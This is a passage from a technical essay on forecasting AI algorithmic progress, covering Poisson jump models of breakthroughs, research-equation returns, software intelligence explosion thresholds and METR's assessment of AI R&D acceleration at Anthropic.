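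The simplest assumption about timing is a Poisson process, in which improvements arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance that none arrives in t years is e^(−λt). If λ is 0.2, this chance is 82% for one year and 37% for five.

If the jump sizes are also independent of each other and of the timing,

mean of ln A(t) = (μ + λE[J]) × t

variance of ln A(t) = λE[J²] × t,

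where E[J] is the average jump size and E[J²] is the average of its square. Because of the square, large improvements matter far more to the spread than to the mean. A 10× improvement adds about 13 times as much to ln A as a 1.2× improvement, but it contributes 160 times as much variance.

The chance of at least one jump larger than x within t years is

1 − e^(−λ × P(J > x) × t).

### An illustration with three sizes

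The following example uses Amodei's three classes of improvement. The arrival rates are invented and the drift is zero.

| Multiplier | Arrivals per year | Jump size | Contribution to the mean | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 3 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 2× | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 10× | 0.2 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.06 |
| Total, before rounding | 3.7 | – | 1.35 | 1.40 |

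A log mean of 1.35 equals about 3.9× a year. The 10× class accounts for a third of the mean and three quarters of the variance.

However, the median year brings only 2.5×, not 3.9×, because four years in five have no 10× improvement. The arithmetic mean of the yearly multiplier is much higher, at e^(λ(E[e^J] − 1)), or 18×, because a few years with very large gains dominate it. A forecaster who writes "expected progress" therefore has to say which of these three numbers they mean.

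The rates in the illustration are invented, but their total is realistic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates algorithmic progress by dividing the growth of time horizons by their sensitivity to compute and subtracting the growth of compute. The result is 1.265 a year in natural logarithms, or 3.5×, with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614 (1.9× to 37×). That interval describes uncertainty about the average rate, whereas the variance in the illustration describes how much progress would vary from year to year if the average were known exactly.

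### Why an annual total can't identify the jumps

An average log gain of 1.35 a year could come from 7.4 improvements a year of 1.2× each, or from one 10× improvement every 20 months. The annual variance would be 0.25 in the first case and 3.1 in the second. A trend fitted to annual totals determines only the sum μ + λE[J], and many combinations of drift (μ), breakthrough rate (λ) and mean log size (E[J]) give the same sum.

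The spread between years contains information about jump sizes, but extracting it takes a long record. With the rates in the illustration, a variance estimated from 11 perfectly measured annual totals would have a standard error of about 70% of the true value. Real annual estimates also contain measurement errors, which look like jumps.

A fitted trend reveals little about discrete breakthroughs, as a test by Ho and colleagues shows. They allowed the rate of progress to change once, at the start of a chosen year, and tried several years from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, gave a pronounced difference. They warn that the test has little statistical power. The test also checks for a lasting change in the growth rate, whereas a single jump raises efficiency without changing the growth rate afterward.

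The size of the jumps affects how far a forecast date can be trusted. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each improvement speeds up the search for the next, so that capability reaches infinity at a finite time. (That point marks where the model breaks down, not an event to expect.) They start every case with the same average logarithmic growth and vary only the size of the improvements.

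| Size of each improvement | Mean time | 5% to 95% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2× | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 10× | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Large, rare improvements make both a very early and a very late date more likely. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations and note that the size of an improvement in their model does not correspond directly to anything observed. If a forecaster counts several small steps as one improvement, the waiting times generally no longer follow the Poisson pattern.

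### How uncertain is the arrival rate?

Forecasters have very few large improvements from which to estimate a rate. In the MIT reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, only two changes in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 improved efficiency by more than 3×: the Transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing of parameters and data.

A Bayesian estimate combines this count with a prior, a distribution for what the forecaster believed beforehand. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known, in effect adds half an event to the count. The estimated rate then follows a gamma distribution with shape 2.5 and rate 11. Its mean is 2.5/11, or 0.23 a year. Its 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.50 a year, so large improvements might come as often as every two years or as rarely as every twenty.

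The chance of at least one in the next five years is 23% at the low end of this interval and 92% at the high end. Averaging over the whole distribution gives

1 − (11/16)^2.5 = 61%.

The number of events is debatable. Chinchilla's 3.7× barely passes the threshold, and raising the threshold to 4× would leave one event and a mean rate of 0.14 a year. Counting reasoning training as a third event and extending the record to 14 years gives 0.25 a year, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.50, so the extra event hardly changes the estimate.

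Uncertainty about the rate widens a long forecast more than a short one. If every large jump has the same size J, the variance it contributes over t years is

0.23 × J² × (t + t²/11).

The first term in the brackets comes from the randomness of arrivals and the second from not knowing their rate. The two are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record, here 11. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the same expression, t + t²/m, for forecasts of technology costs based on m yearly changes.

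### Which distribution of sizes?

Fixed classes are easy to explain, but they rule out any improvement larger than the top class. For example, the Transformer's estimated 352× gain at 2023 scale could not occur as one jump in the illustration. A continuous distribution avoids this problem, but it requires an assumption about improvements larger than any on record.

One common choice is an exponential distribution of jump sizes with mean θ:

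P(J > x) = e^(−x/θ).

The compute multiplier M = e^J then has a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding m falls as a power of m:

P(M > m) = m^(−1/θ).

The mean multiplier is 1/(1 − θ) if θ is below 1 and infinite if θ is 1 or more, which corresponds to an average jump of at least a factor of 2.7. Li and colleagues give an equivalent condition for their model.

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. A forecaster can treat the efficiency multiplier as lognormal, which makes the jump size (the multiplier's logarithm) normal. The mean multiplier is then finite, but some jumps reduce efficiency unless the forecaster excludes them. In the equation that Erdil and Sevilla fitted, the jump size itself is lognormal, so the mean multiplier is infinite whatever the parameters.

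The table compares three models with the same yearly log mean of 1.35 and the same variance of 1.40.

| Jump sizes | Improvements per year | One above 3× every | One of 10× or more every | One above 100× every | Mean yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed classes | 3.7 | 5 years | 5 years | Never | 18× |
| Lognormal | 3.7 | 5 years | 26 years | 200 years | Infinite |
| Exponential | 2.6 | 3 years | 33 years | 2,800 years | 17× |

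Models that agree on the mean and variance can therefore disagree more than sixfold about how often a 10× improvement arrives.

The mean forecast can be infinite even though progress is finite in every simulated history. The average over histories never settles, because one more extreme draw can always outweigh all the others. Fixed classes can also produce an infinite mean when the rate is uncertain. If the gamma distribution above describes the rate of 10× improvements, the mean multiplier is infinite for any forecast longer than about 15 months. Medians and percentiles are safer to report. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost of a technology partly because parameter uncertainty makes the expected cost diverge at long horizons.

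The available records can't settle the choice. Five of the first 40 NanoGPT steps reached 1.2×, and their jump sizes exceeded that threshold by an average of 0.14 in natural-log units. If jump sizes above the threshold follow an exponential distribution, this average is the estimate of θ, and it implies one 10× improvement about every million years. Even the upper 95% limit for θ, 0.35, implies only about one a century. The gain from reasoning training suggests that both rates are far too low for the frontier.

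The lognormal option has weak support. The lognormal row in the table requires a standard deviation of 1.02 for the logarithm of the jump size, which is close to the scatter Erdil and Sevilla found. However, the jumps they studied shrank over time, and they did not measure compute. A sensible approach is to run the forecast with both continuous distributions, cap the largest jump at a stated value, and show how much the results change.

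### Bursts and delays

Improvements often come in clusters, as the NanoGPT records did. A simulation can reproduce this by switching between a low and a high rate, or by multiplying all the rates by a random factor each year. If the factor averages 1, the mean stays the same but the variance grows. In the illustration, a factor with a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise the yearly variance from 1.40 to 1.86.

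Clusters that last for several years matter more, because their effects accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that a technology's unusually good years tend to be followed by more good ones. Ignoring this pattern made their predicted squared errors too small by a factor of about two.

An invention also affects the forecast only once developers use it in the training runs that the forecast covers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that developers may have to optimise a new algorithm for existing hardware and fit it into their infrastructure and conventions. It concludes that a major conceptual breakthrough, if one proves necessary, could take many years to implement at scale.

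If the discovery rate is constant, random delays between discovery and adoption postpone the gains but don't change how many arrive per year in the long run. These delays make short-term forecasts easier, because improvements that developers will adopt next year may already exist. A forecaster can list these candidates separately, each with a probability and a date of adoption, instead of drawing them from the Poisson process.

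Delays have a larger effect when improvements speed up research. Li and colleagues prove that if each gain takes a fixed time to deploy, capability in their model never reaches infinity in finite time, however short the delay. Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and their central figures, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months.

### Overlap and bottlenecks

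Adding the jumps together is correct only if each J measures what the improvement adds to the methods already in use, and published ablations often don't measure this. In the MIT experiments, the combined gain was 67% of the sum of the separate gains on a logarithmic scale. In Patel and Han's experiments, it was 72%.

A forecaster who has only stand-alone multipliers could therefore scale the jumps down by about 30%. In the illustration, multiplying every jump by 0.7 would reduce the log mean from 1.35 to 0.95, or from 3.9× to 2.6× a year, and halve the variance. The discount is rough, because four of the changes in the MIT study overlapped much more than 30%. It would also be wrong for multipliers that a laboratory measured on top of its latest recipe.

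*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that overall AI progress should be smoother than progress on individual parts of AI development. If two parts depend on each other, solving one leaves the other as a bottleneck. If they can replace each other, their advances are at least partly independent, so they average out. Researchers also tend to find the easiest gains first, which leaves fewer large ones to discover.

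This is a good reason not to treat every breakthrough in a component as a jump in overall efficiency, but it is less persuasive for inventions that affect the whole system, such as the Transformer. *A Theory of Growth and Volatility at the Aggregate and Firm level* (Comin and Mulani, 2005) makes a similar distinction for economies. In its model, the variance of a country's productivity growth depends mainly on how often general innovations arrive, meaning those that many firms can adopt. Innovations that belong to one firm mainly affect that firm's own volatility. A jump model for AI should likewise reserve individual jumps for general innovations.

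### Jumps that grow with compute

When an improvement saves proportionally more in larger runs, its jump size needs a second parameter:

J(C) = a + b × ln(C/C₀),

where C is the training compute of the run, a is the jump size at the reference scale C₀, and b is the rate at which the advantage grows. For the Transformer relative to the LSTM, the MIT scaling curves give a b of about 0.39. As an invented example, an improvement worth 1.5× at 10²⁴ FLOP with a b of 0.1 would be worth 2.4× at 10²⁶ FLOP.

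Growth in compute then raises measured efficiency without a new breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be why past progress looks so regular. A forecaster who models this effect explicitly has to remove it from the drift to avoid counting the same gain twice.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, once compute becomes the limit, another jump adds nothing until compute grows. The paper also suggests that if compute stayed limited, researchers might turn to algorithms that make better use of small runs. A distribution of jump sizes estimated during rapid compute growth may therefore not apply when compute stops growing.

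### Gains with a finite stock

A Poisson process never runs out of improvements, which makes it unsuitable for gains with a ceiling. Going from 4-bit numbers to 1-bit numbers, for example, leaves only two halvings. The total arrival rate should then fall as the stock shrinks. If each remaining halving arrives at a rate of ρ a year and the remaining stock is worth S on the logarithmic scale, the expected gain after t years is

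S × (1 − e^(−ρt)).

With two halvings left, S is 1.39, the logarithm of 4. Suppose ρ is 0.2, so the total rate is 0.4 a year at first and 0.2 after the first halving. Over ten years the model averages 1.7 halvings, or 3.3×. A Poisson process that stayed at 0.4 a year would average four halvings, or 16×, which is impossible because only two remain. Even 3.3× is optimistic, because it ignores the loss of quality at very low precision.

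The same form also works for utilisation. S is then the logarithm of the distance to the highest level engineers could realistically reach, though new chips can restore part of this stock.

### Where the model comes from

Economists have long used random, discrete innovations to explain growth. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model of creative destruction, innovations arrive as a Poisson process whose rate depends on the amount of research, and each one raises productivity by the same factor. Their model is the jump model with no drift and a single jump size.

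Samuel Kortum's 1997 model shows how a distribution of breakthrough sizes could arise. Researchers draw new techniques at random from a fixed distribution, and a draw counts only if it beats the best technique so far. If the distribution has a Pareto tail, the logarithm of each improvement over the previous best is exponentially distributed, and its average stays the same as the record rises. This gives the exponential option some theoretical support. But new records arrive at a constant rate only if research effort keeps growing, because each record is harder to beat than the last.

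Farmer and Lafond don't identify individual innovations at all. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t,

where n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock permanently changes the level from which the next year starts. A jump model observed once a year has the same form, except that its shocks are skewed towards large gains.

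One test of a random walk model made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Each forecast used only the data available at a past date and looked up to 20 years ahead. Once the model allowed for correlation between successive years, the errors followed the predicted distribution well. They gave little evidence of heavy tails, and in simulations heavy-tailed shocks mainly increased the errors at short horizons. A random walk is therefore a serious alternative to the jump model for anyone who needs to forecast only total progress over a long period.

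Their data can also be used to check the illustration. Technologies that improved faster were more volatile, and a straight-line fit gives K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement. At a rate of 1.35 this predicts a standard deviation of 1.05, while a fit on logarithmic scales predicts 0.63. The illustration's 1.18 is somewhat high but not absurd. Both predictions extrapolate beyond the data, though, because even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the set, improved by only 0.84 a year. The data also measure costs rather than FLOP.

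### Two AI models built from discrete ideas

The Median Group, a small research group, built a timeline model on the assumption that AI advances by accumulating fundamental insights. It listed past insights, and the user guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* explains that the approach tries to separate better understanding from greater computing power. The result depends heavily on the user's guess, and a count of insights doesn't show how much compute each one saves.

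The forecaster Eli Lifland designed a more detailed simulator, described in working notes called *Pseudocode for the model*. The simulator starts with a pool of 10,000 candidate experiments. For each one, it draws an expected efficiency multiplier and the time needed to design, program, run and analyse the experiment, all from lognormal distributions. Ten research teams work through the pool, each running up to three experiments at once.

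A number called taste represents how much better a team is at choosing experiments than a random searcher. A team with taste T picks T experiments at random and chooses the one with the highest multiplier per unit of researcher time it requires. If these ratios were lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1 (an assumed value), a team with a taste of 10 would typically choose an experiment with 4.5 times the median ratio. A taste of 100 would raise this to about 12 times, so further increases in taste help less.

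After a team analyses a finished experiment, the program multiplies total algorithmic efficiency by the experiment's multiplier. This raises effective compute, which speeds up design, programming and analysis according to a schedule that Lifland set by hand. The schedule doesn't shorten the time experiments take to run. Breakthroughs therefore arrive at random, but their timing depends on choices and bottlenecks rather than on a fixed rate λ.

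The notes say that simply multiplying improvements together may be wrong. They suggest letting improvements strengthen each other, partly replace each other or make older ones obsolete, which might fit history better. Lifland chose the constants so that the median run without automation looked reasonable, which is a plausibility check. The notes mention fitting the simulator to Epoch AI's curves only as a possibility.

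No published AI forecast appears to have fitted a jump model to a dataset of compute multipliers. The nearest equivalent is Erdil and Sevilla's work on records. They fitted models to the first ten records in each video-game category and predicted the later improvements with an average absolute error of 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for a forecast of no improvement. The squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, fell by only 4%. Most of the squared error came from a few very large improvements, which none of their models predicted well.

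### Fitting and testing a jump model

A panel of experts surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) ranked the validation of forecasts among the highest priorities for research on AI forecasting. A jump model needs validation more than most models because it has so many adjustable parts. The procedure below combines methods from the studies above.

1. Define the target, such as the training compute needed for a fixed loss at 10²⁵ FLOP. Set a minimum jump size, and record each larger improvement with its adoption date and its gain over the methods then in use. Keep training gains apart from savings in inference.

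2. Estimate the arrival rate of each size class from its count, using a gamma distribution as above. Fit the sizes separately, and allow for the missing small improvements. For exponential sizes, θ is the average amount by which the recorded jumps exceed the minimum.

3. Choose the drift so that μ + λE[J] matches the measured trend over the same period. If the trend is 2.8× a year, or 1.04 in logarithms, and recorded jumps supply 0.6, the drift is 0.44. Adding jumps to the full 1.04 would count them twice.

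4. Simulate many histories. For each one, draw the uncertain parameters first and then the arrivals and sizes. Apply overlap, delays, dependence on compute and ceilings before adding up the total.

5. Repeat the exercise from past dates, using only what forecasters knew then. A forecast made in 2017 can't use the Transformer's estimated value at 2023 scale. Compare the results with those of a constant trend and a random walk with drift.

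6. Check whether the 80% intervals contain about 80% of the outcomes, and score the probability that each model gave to what happened. Examine the largest jumps separately, since an average score can look good while the model misses all of them.

Forecasts from successive years share most of their data, so their errors are not independent. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by generating artificial histories from their model, making the same overlapping forecasts on them and comparing the errors with those from the real data. Forecasters can test a jump model the same way.

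The added detail may not be worth having. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts that also use cumulative production. The two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, and including production helped only slightly. A jump model whose median forecast is no more accurate than a random walk's may still be useful if the forecaster can show that it gives better probabilities for extreme outcomes.

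Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish a constant arrival rate from an accelerating one with an error of at most 5%. With their assumed strength of feedback, the observer needs 130 improvements if each is worth 1%, 30 if each is worth 10% and 9 if each is worth 2×. In practice the observer would need more, because the calculation assumes that the starting rate and the size of the possible acceleration are known.

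There won't be enough data to estimate the rate of the largest breakthroughs well for decades. The relative error of an estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so reducing it to 25% takes 16 events, or 80 years at 0.2 events a year. A forecaster can borrow information from other fields, as Erdil and Sevilla did by pooling many games and benchmarks, but should also publish results for a low and a high rate. The illustration's 3.9× a year falls to 2.7× if 10× improvements arrive at 0.05 a year instead of 0.2, and rises to 7.7× if they arrive at 0.50 a year.

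## What makes improvements arrive faster or slower, and how do forecasts represent it?

Improvements should arrive faster as laboratories add researchers and chips and AI systems do more of the work, but slower as researchers use up the easiest ideas, which they tend to pursue first. A jump model with a fixed arrival rate leaves out these influences, since it assumes that improvements come equally often however much research anyone does. Economists describe the influences with a research equation, and many quantitative forecasts of AI contain some version of it.

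### The research equation

The standard form comes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is the amount of research, then

growth rate of A = k × R^p / A^q,

where k is a constant. The exponent p allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the pace. The exponent q measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that the field has already used up: removing duplicated text from web data, and Chinchilla's rebalancing of parameters and data.

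Research needs both people and chips for experiments. A simple way to combine L researchers with experiment compute E is

R = L^s × E^(1−s),

where s is the weight on researchers. With invented values of 0.5 for s and 0.6 for p, ten times as many researchers on the same chips would do only 3.2 times as much research, and the pace of progress would only double. If researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all, extra researchers add nothing once the chips are fully occupied.

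The two exponents matter mainly through their ratio, the returns parameter r = p/q. Davidson describes r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. For steady progress, p times the growth rate of research must equal q times the growth rate of efficiency, so a forecaster can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, both in logarithms. If efficiency improves 3× a year while inputs double, r is 1.6. If inputs grow 4× a year instead, r is 0.8. The estimate is therefore as sensitive to errors in measuring research effort as to errors in measuring efficiency.

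### Why the threshold is 1

While people do the research, efficiency can improve steadily only if the research effort keeps growing. This changes if AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(p−q).

If r is above 1, p is larger than q and each gain speeds up the next. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. In each of the invented cases below, the first doubling takes six months.

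| p | q | r | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 6.9 months | 7.9 months |

In the first case the doubling times add up to 46 months, after which the equation gives infinite efficiency. Some limit missing from the equation would stop the process before then. Forecasters call such acceleration, with no growth in chips or human researchers, a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from historical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

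Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the uncertainty is substantial.

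The calculation also needs a rate of improvement for inference efficiency, but most published rates describe training. The number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on the compute needed for inference.

### More improvements, or larger ones?

The research equation gives a growth rate, which a jump model has to split between how often improvements arrive and how large they are. In Aghion and Howitt's model, more research makes improvements arrive more often but doesn't change their size. A forecaster could instead keep the arrival rate fixed and assume that more research makes the improvements larger.

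More frequent improvements and larger improvements can give the same average progress, but larger ones make progress more uncertain. In the illustration with three classes of improvement, yearly log progress had a mean of 1.35 and a variance of 1.40. Doubling either all the arrival rates or all the jump sizes raises the mean to 2.70, but doubling the rates raises the variance to 2.8, while doubling the sizes raises it to 5.6.

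Nearly all the recent acceleration in the NanoGPT records came from more frequent records of about the same size, which favours modelling faster progress as a higher arrival rate. Training compute, by contrast, enlarges the gains from scale-dependent improvements that developers have already found. A reasonable model would therefore let research effort set the arrival rate and let training compute change the jump sizes.

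AI labour may also raise the arrival rates of some improvements more than others. METR has proposed an "apple-picking" model, in which AI agents can find improvements only up to a certain difficulty. If agents doubled the arrival rate of 1.2× improvements in the illustration from 3 to 6 a year but did not affect larger ones, log-average progress would rise from 3.9× to 6.7× a year. It would rise to 15× if all three classes arrived twice as often.

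### What one improvement costs

In July 2026 METR estimated how much labour goes into a NanoGPT record. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussion, then multiplied Claude's estimates by 1.58 because they were lower than the contributors'. For records since January 2025, METR's estimate is about 16 hours of work per 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, doubling training speed would cost about $170,000 in labour.

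The effort needed for each improvement hardly changed while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Taken literally, this means that q is close to zero and ideas were not getting harder to find, which would make r very large. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The contributors said that good ideas were becoming scarcer, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate.

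The $2,500 figure also excludes the work of the researchers whose papers inspired some records. Before 2025, when contestants were mostly importing known techniques, a 1% gain cost about $200. Original changes took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% gain as copied ones. Contestants can borrow ideas from the whole field, so their results are a poor guide to how quickly a leading laboratory runs out of ideas.

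It is also a poor guide to the cost of experiments at leading laboratories, where they make up a substantial share of research costs. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

METR used the cost of human-made gains as a benchmark for AI agents. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same gain. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more than people would. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, at $3,300. With up to $10,000 for chips and model use, it found a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 found about 1%.

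These figures may understate what agents could do, because 70–90% of the money in most runs went on experiments that METR thinks the agents ran inefficiently. But the horizon also depends on how much people would have to spend for the same gain, which is uncertain. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000 rather than $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

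### Choosing better experiments

AI can also speed up research by making better use of the chips available for experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results, a skill called experimental research taste. In each of eight tasks, the model being tested decided what to try and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carried it out. Human experts worked with the same coding agent, and experts and models each had 40 hours on one H100 chip.

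A model gets a multiplier of 2 if it uses half the compute to match the score of the best human attempt at a task, from a group of 24 experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the human attempts on average. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

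In the research equation, this skill multiplies the experiment compute E. With the invented s of 0.5, a multiplier of 2.3 would produce 1.5 times as much research from the same people and chips.

A second measure from the same experiment shows no acceleration. The models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of compute used, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The first measure matters to a laboratory that wants known kinds of gains sooner, while the second matters more to one that hopes for results beyond its experts' reach. The tasks have quick feedback and results that are easy to check, so they provide little evidence about choosing an experiment that takes months or works only at the largest scale.

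### How much faster is Anthropic progressing?

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff examined internal data and interviewed researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

METR's assessment concludes that Anthropic is improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own capability index, growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall uncertainty is wider, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it as saying that it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*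 (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls that share very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, that share implies that it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's use in research. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Reasoning training is an obvious candidate, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found an acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models.

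Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, those who used the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

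The volume of code raises the same difficulty. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, applies standard economic models to this figure and concludes that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

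Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements.

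METR lists possible errors in both directions. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

The doubling applies to capability rather than to algorithmic efficiency. In the Rosetta Stone results, algorithms supplied about 0.3 of the 0.55 units of capability that the strongest models gained each year. If total progress became 1.9 times as fast and the contribution of compute stayed the same, algorithms would have to supply about 0.8 units a year, or 2.7 times as much as before. The study's estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains would then rise from 6× a year to more than 100×. Such a high figure suggests that part of the rise on the index comes from training aimed at well-specified tasks rather than from general gains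 in efficiency.

### What could hold automated research back

METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Tadepalli's model shows why automation may bring less progress than the simple equation predicts. That equation treats research as one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, all of which must be done. As AI becomes more capable, it can do a larger share of these tasks, and as it becomes more efficient, it can do more work on them with the same chips.

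If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise total research by more than a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limits are as follows.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Maximum increase in research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2× |
| 50% | 5.9× |
| 90% | About 370× |

The first row uses a figure that Chan and colleagues report from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The match is loose because a share of work isn't quite the same as a share of tasks.

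A software intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Each has its own r, and the lower one determines the outcome. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that draw all the inputs at random, an explosion occurs 49% of the time, and efficiency has the lower r in 80% of draws.

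The most important unknown is how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers and leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on such shortages mixed. The limited data suggest that no explosion could happen if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, but nobody knows how far this method will work. A training run can also take three months or more, and adding researchers can't directly shorten it.

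*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates where the present falls on this scale. By its calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, 9% compounds to 2.4× and 15% to 4×. The paper appeared in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and notes that the gain per point had been rising.

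### Does algorithmic progress slow when compute does?

If some improvements save more in larger runs, historical estimates of r are too high for a period of flat compute. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a design that saves 4× in large runs but only 1.1× in small ones. A developer who measures the saving after scaling up would find 4×. In a software intelligence explosion, compute would hardly grow, so the same discovery would save much less.

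Davidson accepts the objection but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare each new model with algorithms that are only months or a year old. In another invented example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of 3.3×. To remove the bias, it should instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×.

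Even this modest correction matters when r is near the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5× is about three quarters of 3.3×, so r would fall by a quarter. An r of 1.9 would become 1.4, but 1.2 would become 0.9, and Tadepalli's 1.07 would become 0.8. Davidson's numbers are only illustrations, and how companies measure their progress is a guess, so Davidson asks them to publish both calculations.

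The reply is also weaker for estimates of r based on many years of public data. Over a longer period, compute grows more after the first discoveries, and the estimate can include more of that growth.

In the same invented example, compute grows 3× a year and measured algorithmic gains are 3.3× a year, so an ordinary forecast has effective compute growing about 10× a year. If a chip slowdown stopped compute from growing, effective compute would grow only 2.5× a year, because the developer would lose the larger runs and part of the algorithmic gain. That figure excludes any further slowdown from a shortage of compute for experiments.

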